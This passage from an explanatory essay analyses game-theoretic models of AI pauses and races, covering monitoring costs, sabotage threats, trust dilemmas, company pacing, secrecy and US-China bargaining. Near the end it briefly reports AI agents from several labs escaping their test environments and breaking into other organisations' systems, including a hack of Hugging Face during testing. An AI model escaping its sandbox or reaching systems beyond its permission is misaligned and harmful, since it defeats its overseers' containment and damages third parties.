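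In the model's main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time. If the other does find out, it restarts its own program, and both are back to 1.0. With q as the chance that the rival finds out in time, cheating is worth

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

This falls below 2.5 once q is more than about 32 percent. As the time for discovery shrinks, inspectors have to monitor more closely to keep q that high, which costs more. In the example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once a cheat could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

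| Assumption | Last month at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

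The limit of 31.8 months comes from the example's assumption of a 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it depends only on computing power continuing to grow while models do not advance. An agreement that also stopped the growth in chips would prevent the effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries went further and dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose a milder treaty to keep today's AI in use.

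In the model, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating by making it unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That is far too often for anyone who believes the ladder argument. Cutting that success rate to 5 percent at the start of the pause would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, or about four and a half times what either country in the example would pay for.

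Gan's penalty is also weak because the country that imposes it has to restart a dangerous race. In one version of the model, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so the follower can cheat without fear of punishment. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

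### Threatening sabotage

A country could instead punish a cheat by sabotaging its project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would start with covert cyberattacks on training and could go as far as striking data centers. States that expected this would not make the attempt. The threat requires no treaty, and a state could carry it out without joining a race.

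The threat of attack is hard to use because its trigger is unclear. A missile launch is a single event that radar can detect, but a bid for dominance through AI could begin with a large purchase of chips, a very large training run, a better algorithm or a decision to hand most research over to AI systems. A government that strikes at the first of these may start a war over a harmless project, but if it waits for certainty it may act too late. The state being deterred doesn't know which step will provoke an attack either, so it may keep taking small ones.

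Gan's results for two equal rivals suggest that the definition of the trigger matters a great deal. If a six-month lead is enough to be decisive, no pause can hold at the main example's monitoring cost. If it takes twelve months, a pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it takes eighteen, until month 22.8. Rivals who disagree about how long a lead is decisive will also disagree about when sabotage is justified.

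An agreed limit on training could supply the missing trigger, since a run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP is a definite event. But a country could still make progress through better methods without exceeding the limit. Without a treaty's inspectors, each government would also have to rely on its own spies to learn that another country had exceeded it.

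## The case that shared danger can make rivals slow down without a treaty

Inspectors, sanctions and sabotage would matter less if rivals had their own reasons to hold back. An AI catastrophe might ruin the company or country that caused it along with everyone else. Some economists and philosophers think this shared danger could slow competitors down without a treaty, provided each believes the others are slowing down too.

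The heads of two leading developers have hinted that they see things this way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe a discussion at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause provided that all his competitors stopped as well. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In a prisoners' dilemma, a selfish company would answer no, because it would gain by racing while the others paused. But the two executives risked nothing by answering this way, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do.

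### Prisoners' dilemma or trust dilemma

A common argument against a pause is that the AI race between countries is a prisoners' dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better described as a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races.

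What separates the two games is whether a country would still want to build superintelligence if it were sure that its rival would not. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a simple way to work this out. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a country, losing it is worth −1, and losing control of the AI is worth −9 to both sides. If neither builds, both get 0. With p as the chance that the winner loses control, a country that builds alone can expect

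(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

This is positive when p is below 10 percent, so the country would build even if its rival held back, and the game is a prisoners' dilemma. Above 10 percent, it would rather hold back too. If losing control were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover would fall to 1 percent. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had claimed that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was well above 50 percent. In this game, the crossover reaches 50 percent only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

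The post points out that the size of the loss from coming second does not affect the crossover. A larger loss does make a country less willing to hold back, though, because its rival may build anyway. The table uses the payoffs above, and its last column shows how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before doing the same is the better choice.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Payoff from building alone | Kind of game | Confidence needed to hold back |
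|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | Prisoners' dilemma | No confidence is enough |
| 11% | −0.1 | Trust dilemma | 90% |
| 20% | −1.0 | Trust dilemma | 44% |
| 50% | −4.0 | Trust dilemma | 11% |

When the danger is only just high enough to turn a prisoners' dilemma into a trust dilemma, cooperation is hardly easier. If losing the race were five times as bad as winning is good, a country facing a 20 percent risk would need to be 71 percent sure, rather than 44 percent, that its rival would slow down too.

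Rivals may also disagree about p. If one government thinks the risk is 20 percent and the other thinks it is 5 percent, the first would hold back if it trusted the second, but the second would build regardless. A pause is stable only if each government's own estimate of p is above the crossover.

Other writers reach similar conclusions with less math. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, writes that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-time prisoners' dilemma between the United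 States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Much of this disagreement is about the payoffs, which nobody has a good way to measure.

### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

Rivals can watch each other and react, which a model with a single choice between building and holding back leaves out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which two companies can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. It appeared that September, shortly after Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

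In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle at the time. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither company can change. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate never falls, and may rise, as the leader gets further above the threshold. A catastrophe ends both companies' profits forever.

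Before any catastrophe, a company with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

Here α is how fast a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more when they advance together. A company that races moves at speed 1, and one that paces moves along the safety threshold at speed g.

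The result depends on what they call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly as much as it is worth under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Their Theorem 1 compares it with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
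| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

When the hazard is constant above the threshold, each cutoff equals the profit growth a company gives up by pacing. If both companies race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g and their profits by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below that profit gain, both would rather race, even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace. A company that slows down alone loses more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. The hazard must exceed that amount for slowing down to be the better choice regardless of what the rival does.

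Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. They choose a hazard that rises in proportion to the distance above the safety threshold, at a rate that makes the effective hazard 0.9, and they set the discount rate, which measures how much less a company values later profits, at 3. One company starts exactly on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival starts at 0.10. The leader's payoffs, per unit of its initial profit, are:

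| What the leader does | What the rival does | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 0.3448 |
| Paces until the rival catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.3396 |
| Paces throughout | Races until it catches up, then paces | 0.3699 |

The first two figures are the paper's, and the third follows from its formula. Slowing down costs the leader 1.5 percent if the rival never reciprocates and gains it 7 percent if the rival does. A leader that was unsure which would happen and cared only about average outcomes would do better to slow down if it thought the chance of reciprocation was above about 17 percent. The model includes no such uncertainty, because in equilibrium each company correctly expects what the other will do. Racing can therefore persist at an effective hazard of 0.9 even though both companies would earn more by pacing.

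The company that is ahead has to slow down first. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower keeps racing until it has caught up. If it went slower, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to wait at all. Slowing down first could be politically difficult for a government that regards its lead as a matter of national security. A different model, by economists including Wioletta Dziuda, gives some support for going first. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that a company that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

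Faster safety work, a higher hazard and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. In the example, if the safety threshold rose at g = 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, companies can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach, but only if both earn at least as much by pacing as by racing.

Restraint also depends on the companies not being too far above the safety threshold. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same. Two equally advanced companies would then pause for safety work to catch up only if it needed less than about 0.12 units of time. If it needed longer, they would race forever, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. Companies that could not see the threshold might discover they had crossed it only when stopping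 was no longer worthwhile for them.

The hazard also has to be very high by ordinary standards. Suppose two companies' profits would grow 60 percent a year if they raced and 20 percent if they paced. With a constant hazard, pacing is worth more only if racing carries more than a 25 percent chance of catastrophe every year, since 1.6 × 0.75 = 1.2. This example assumes the companies care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also counted the harm to society would be readier to slow down. But fast growth gives even a company that fully believes in the danger a strong reason to keep racing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) even find conditions in which firms race when reaching AGI has become a losing bet.

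### What secrecy does to restraint

The analysis so far assumes that each company can see exactly how advanced its rival is. But AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a new model stays hidden for a fixed lag, L. A company that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap.

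If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag. Between the two, pacing can hold only up to a longest lag, L*, at which secretly racing becomes exactly as profitable as pacing. This last result requires that the hazard never reach the upper cutoff, which rules out the steadily rising hazard in their worked example. With a constant hazard and the same α, β, g and discount rate, their formula gives:

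| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Although the units of time are arbitrary, the longest tolerable lag shrinks by about 85 percent when the hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Companies facing a moderate danger therefore need to see each other's progress almost immediately, while those facing an extreme danger can tolerate a lot of secrecy. If the lag exceeds L*, both companies would still prefer pacing to racing, but each would gain by secretly breaking away, much as in a prisoners' dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators within companies could shorten the lag.

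Their version probably understates the effect of secrecy, because it assumes a hidden model creates no danger until its developer releases it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was still testing them. If hidden models are dangerous too, a company that faithfully slowed down could still be destroyed in a race it did not know about.

### A threshold that nobody can see

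Both companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can see where the safety threshold is and how fast it is moving, so they always know whether they are at risk of a catastrophe, though not when one will happen. The model therefore shows that self-interest can support restraint when the threshold is known, but leaves open whether it can do so when nobody knows where the threshold is.

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh had written two months earlier, comes closer to that case. In its model, two companies advance at the same speed until they stop, and they cannot start again. The hazard depends on how advanced the leader is, and it disappears once both have stopped. This is equivalent to a danger threshold whose location nobody knows, although everyone knows how likely it is to lie at each point. If the leader gets a little further without a catastrophe, everyone learns that the threshold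 is not in the stretch it just covered.

The companies still stop when they reach a point where advancing a little further alone would add less to a company's profits than it would take away through the risk of ruin. If one stops there, the other will see it and stop too. Each company knows this, so each can stop without fear that the other will pull ahead. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could not respond to one another's contributions in this way. The danger in their game also depended on the group's total, whereas the last AI company still advancing decides the risk by itself.

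Rivals can still run a large risk before they stop. Suppose that each month of development raises a company's profits by 3 percent, and that the monthly chance of catastrophe starts at 1 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every month. Both companies stop after 20 months, when the monthly chance reaches 3 percent. By then, the cumulative chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. A company with no active rival would have stopped at the same time in this example, so the risk comes from caring only about profit. Competition can delay stopping when a rival's advances make a company's own progress more valuable.

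Stopping also becomes harder when companies learn of each other's decisions late. Each would then prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. An August version, *Racing to Ruin*, describes the result as a war of attrition. If the delay is long enough, there can be an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops, which makes catastrophe certain.

Trust matters in a similar way. Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies that would stop immediately if they were sure of each other, but each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in ruin. At an intermediate level, the companies may either stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust, because it reduces what a company loses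 by waiting to see whether its rival stops first, so neither wants to stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when monitoring is very fast.

This argument assumes that both companies know the odds. If their guesses about the hazard differed, the more optimistic company would keep going after its rival wanted to stop, and the rival would have to decide whether to stop anyway.

### Four strategic worlds

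*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to states deciding whether to pause superintelligence development. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe.

Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which is disastrous for both. A state that wins while pausing has no such risk. Four quantities determine what they do:

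- the frontrunner's lead
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, which makes the result of the race depend less on who is ahead

Different values lead to four strategic worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the result depends on what each state expects the other to do. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

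The table gives the cost of losing control at which each world begins and ends, calculated from the paper's formulas. Uncertainty is 0.1 in the paper's low case and 0.2 in its moderate case.

| Situation | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all, low uncertainty | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| Same, with moderate uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | None | Above 2.2 |
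| Same as the first row, but winner's advantage is 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | None | Above 5.9 |
| Same as the first row, but frontrunner leads by 0.2 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

If losing control were three times as bad as winning is good, two equal rivals could settle on either racing or pausing under low uncertainty about who will win, but would both pause under moderate uncertainty. Greater uncertainty favors a pause because racing alone gives a state less of an advantage. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time under low uncertainty, but only 68 percent under moderate uncertainty. In both cases, it has a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins.

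This is consistent with the climate experiments, because the uncertainty here is about the prize and weakens the reason to race. In the superintelligence model, everyone knows that racing carries a 15 percent risk, so the model does not cover cases where the danger threshold is unknown.

Roussel and colleagues say their measure of uncertainty covers whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. A state that pauses can still win, and it does so without risk. Their pause is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to the long halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, in which nobody would get superintelligence or its benefits. Countries would probably find such a halt less attractive than the model suggests.

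They acknowledge other simplifications. The states choose only once, although pausing might become less attractive over time as further safety work brings smaller gains. They model only two states and expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker, whereas an American president, for example, may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest.

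Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They point to the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a poll that year in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments began to set up. This evidence shows that concern spread, but not that any government came to fear losing control more than losing the race. None of the states they mention stopped its developers, and setting up a safety institute demands less of a state than giving up a lead.

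## The case that common limits would fail or come too soon

In these models, a country can benefit from restraint because its rival may hold back too. Some critics of common limits doubt that the rival would, either because the race would be hard to stop or because Washington and Beijing would not bargain honestly. Others object to the limits themselves, because the danger may be far away or because the limits would favor the companies already in the lead.

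### A danger that cancels out

One model, first posted in December 2025, suggests that a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone, however bad it is. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two rivals, either of whom can be first to deploy AGI. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AI stays under control and is worth V, of which the slower rival gets a share S. With probability 1 − π nobody can control it, and each side loses D. The payoffs are:

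- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Being beaten: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, because the loser of the race suffers the disaster along with the winner. When a country subtracts one payoff from the other to see which it prefers, that loss drops out. Deploying first is better whenever V is more than

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear in this formula, so a worse catastrophe makes nobody more cautious. But D matters a great deal to whether deployment is worth it at all. Deploying first has a positive payoff only if V is more than

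(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the gap between these two values the suicide region. Inside it, each side rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by it, because it expects to lose even more if the other side deploys first.

Suppose that deploying costs 1, the AI is worth 10, the winner takes everything, and the chance of losing control is 20 percent.

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from being beaten | Advantage of going first | Values of V in the suicide region |
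|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −13 | −20 | 7 | 1.25 to 26.25 |
| 1,000 | −193 | −200 | 7 | 1.25 to 251.25 |

The danger can even speed up the race. If each side thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of staying under control and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, the advantage of going first rises from 7 to 17 when D is 100, and to 107 when D is 1,000. Tan calls this increase the saviour premium. He points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified joining the race by saying, in effect, that they would be more careful than the others.

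The result needs three assumptions:

- The loser of the race gets almost nothing.
- Each side suffers as much from its rival's catastrophe as from its own, and the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys.
- If one side waits, the other deploys.

Relaxing the assumption about the prize helps only if the rivals share the prize almost equally. In the example with D at 100, the suicide region would close only if the loser were guaranteed 49 percent of the prize.

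The assumption that the rival will deploy matters most. If both sides wait, neither loses anything, so a country that trusted its rival to wait would compare −13 for deploying with 0 for waiting, instead of with −20. On Tan's payoffs, a country should wait if it thinks there is more than a 35 percent chance that its rival will wait too. When D is 1,000, a 3.5 percent chance is enough. A larger catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier once mutual restraint is possible, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that enough danger can make rivals slow down.

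Tan knows of this objection and cites a 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which Lisa Abraham and colleagues reached much the same result. He answers that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That may be a fair description of how the two governments behave, but Tan assumes these beliefs rather than deriving them from his model. The model also compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and does not follow the race over time.

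Tan also contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which he thinks deter because a country that does not attack survives. His formula for a nuclear first strike is the same as his formula for deploying AGI when the winner takes everything. The difference in his model is that waiting is not safe with AGI, though it would be if the rival could not deploy. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could let a country stop racing while it knew its rival was far behind. But he warns that near the end of the race the same monitoring could set off a sprint, because the country behind would see that it was about to lose. He therefore wants monitoring combined with an agreement to share the gains. His model is a good argument against pauses that rest on promises alone, because promises don't change the payoffs, but a much weaker one against limits with checks.

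### Whether Washington and Beijing would bargain in good faith

Monitoring and sharing would both have to be negotiated, and some American experts think China would not negotiate honestly. One is Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In May 2026, days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government treats safety talks mainly as a way to obtain American technology.

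McGuire's main evidence is the only official dialogue the United States and China had held on AI, in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on chips. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Washington and Moscow also signed their first nuclear agreements nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and China never went through anything like it.

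McGuire accepts that the United States and China both have an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. But he estimates that China is only eight months behind, and expects it to refuse or break real constraints as long as it thinks it can catch up. He recommends closing the loopholes in export controls until the American lead reaches eighteen or twenty-four months. He argues that Beijing would then want limits on American AI, and would be afraid to cheat because superior American models could detect violations.

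Gan's model of a pause gives this some support, since no pause in the model can last when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. The difficulty is on the American side of the bargain, because a government two years ahead would have even less reason to accept limits than one eight months ahead. A single meeting in 2024 is also weak evidence of how China would behave now. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the same month that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. One change since 2024 was that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, as Tech Times (2026) reported.

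American officials have been open about wanting to stay ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the Beijing summit that talks on AI were possible "because we are in the lead", according to Tech Times. In September, after Amodei called for slower development, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the United States must beat China, and dismissed fears about AI, saying "The whole thing is a hoax" (Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*).

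China's government also rejected the call that week. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times wrote that Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI. Guo was more conciliatory the next day, saying that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control, with the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

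These refusals are weaker evidence than they seem of whether China would accept equal limits. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* pointed out that Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports to China, so Beijing was responding to a slowdown that would have left it behind. A government that expects its rival to race will refuse to slow down whether it is in a prisoners' dilemma or a trust dilemma. Trump's remark is more worrying for supporters of limits, because a president who really believes the danger is a hoax would want to build even if he were sure that China had stopped.

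Bharath Reddy, who studies technology and geopolitics at India's Takshashila Institution, describes two versions of the same trap in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*. Companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries cannot because of other countries. He expects the two governments to leave capabilities alone and to cooperate, if at all, on narrower matters:

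- notifying each other of serious incidents
- common methods for testing models
- identity checks on people who want to use models with dangerous hacking abilities

None of these measures requires either side to give up a lead. That makes them easier to agree on, and in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But measures that let both sides keep their leads would not stop anyone from crossing a danger threshold.

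### Whether the danger is too distant

Some prominent technologists share part of Trump's scepticism. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the alarm over Mythos in April 2026 as "BS from self-delusion", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejects Anthropic's 50 percent job loss prediction*. Steven Sinofsky, who used to lead products at Microsoft, makes a milder case in *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it and may hold back innovation as a result. He, Jaffee and Puccini also discuss why existing laws may already deal with many of the risks.

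The objection that limits would come too soon has some force when the threshold is unknown. The danger may begin decades from now or not at all, so a limit chosen today could forbid useful models for no benefit. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as a pause. The pause is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts the whole risk at a tenth of a percent should reject it, while someone who thinks the pause would remove a 10 percent risk should accept it, even if it did nine times as much harm. Game theory cannot determine which estimate of the risk is right.

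How much people give up by accepting a limit also depends on where it is set. The MIRI treaty would have ruled out training models already in use in 2025, so people who think the danger is remote have good reason to oppose it. They would give up very little by accepting a ban on AI that copies itself without permission, because if they are right, developers will not come close to building such AI for years.

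Tan, like Scher and colleagues, would rather a limit be too strict than too loose, because the world can still get delayed benefits later but cannot recover from ruin. The claim about benefits is only partly true, because people who die of a disease that a delayed AI system would have helped to cure will never receive them.

The events of 2026 make it hard to claim that AI poses no serious danger yet. Mythos found nearly 300 flaws in Firefox, where an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20, according to Tech Times. Reddy writes that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all escaped their test environments within a few months and got into other organisations' systems. But he blames badly designed test environments, which better engineering could fix without any limit on capability. The incidents are strong evidence that current models can do damage, but weaker evidence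 that a catastrophe beyond human control is close.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks business incentives already push companies towards caution. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous product-liability claims, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. This is plausible for disasters that courts and customers would survive. For anything worse, Tan points out, a company would have to pay a deposit before deployment, since nobody would be left to collect the money afterwards. He calculates that full deterrence requires a deposit of twice what each side would lose, which for a global catastrophe is more than any company or state could pay.

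### Whether limits would protect the leaders

Sacks also suspects the motives of the companies asking for limits. He called Anthropic and OpenAI a "duopoly" and told them to slow down on their own if they were worried. He said that demanding regulation first would look like an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

The commentator Erick Erickson argues in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that audits are a fixed cost, which weighs far more on small companies. A $20 million audit would take 0.1 percent of the sales of a company that sells $20 billion a year, but 40 percent of the sales of a startup that sells $50 million. Liability, he argues, grows with what a product does and so falls on large companies too. He cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and,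 he says, never approved a new major carrier.

Investors in startups have a similar worry about open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, discuss the push to restrict such models and what would happen if a handful of frontier developers came to dominate. Ben Horowitz, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, considers open models critical to security, innovation and competition. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be hard to reconcile with open models, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once others have copies.

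Horowitz's firm has its own interests. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, finds its talk of defending "little tech" hollow, since its other founder, Marc Andreessen, has sat on Meta's board for years. Erickson's argument has a similar weakness. He names Meta as the competitor most exposed to new rules, but also says that it made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily pay for audits. Joe Lonsdale is harder to dismiss because he invests in Anthropic and has still warned that the rules it favours could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

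We cannot judge whether AI is dangerous from either side's self-interest. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, sensibly points out that a real danger and a commercial advantage can exist together, and suggests asking who could afford to comply with a given rule. By that test, requiring every developer to buy expensive audits would favour the leaders, while limiting only the most advanced models would work against them. Erickson says open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That gap would shrink if only the leaders had to slow down.

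Amodei's proposals contain both kinds of rule. His second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, asks Congress for mandatory testing and for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops better AI. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and accuses him of seeking rules that his allies would run. A leading company can also profit from rules that are too weak. In October, thezvi's newsletter *AI #191* reported on a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and judged the bill weaker than a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

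Sacks told the two companies to slow down without waiting for Washington and "agree not to build" superintelligence. But Erickson notes that competitors who discuss how fast each will move risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. A company that slowed down alone would avoid that risk but lose ground to the others.

The most specific complaint is that the inspectors may not be independent. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that should place evaluators inside companies. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, points out that METR gets part of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The article adds that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy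 Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. These ties don't prove that the evaluators would be lenient, but they give rival companies reason to doubt them, and the Chinese government even more reason. An international limit would therefore need inspectors whom the companies neither choose nor pay.

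## Whether the danger has a sharp edge or rises with capability

Even inspectors whom everyone trusted would need to know what limit to enforce. If AI becomes dangerous abruptly at some level of capability, they have to keep developers below that level. If the danger grows a little with each improvement, governments have to choose a limit without a clear threshold to base it on, then defend it against people who ask why it can't be slightly higher.

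### What an edge does for cooperation

Suppose two rival developers take turns improving their models. Each improvement earns its developer 21 but can harm both of them. In one case, the danger has a sharp edge. The first five improvements between them do no harm, and the sixth causes each developer a loss of 100. Whoever made the sixth would lose 79 overall, so if both know where the edge is, they stop at five without a treaty.

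In another world, the first improvement does 2 of harm to each developer, the second does 4, the third 6, and so on. The pair again does best by stopping after the fifth, because the sixth earns its maker 21 but does 24 of harm to the pair. The maker bears only 12 of that harm, so it still gains by going ahead. Improvements continue until the tenth, which earns its maker 21 and does it 20 of harm. By then the pair has lost 10 overall, when it could have gained 45 by stopping at five. Self-interest eventually stops the race, but too late, and there is no sign at the fifth improvement that the developers should stop there.

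In Barrett's climate models, which have the same structure, a sharp threshold restrained countries only when they knew roughly where it was. A sharp threshold in an unknown place may therefore be the worst case, because the harm is sudden but the threat of it doesn't deter anyone.

### Where an edge might come from

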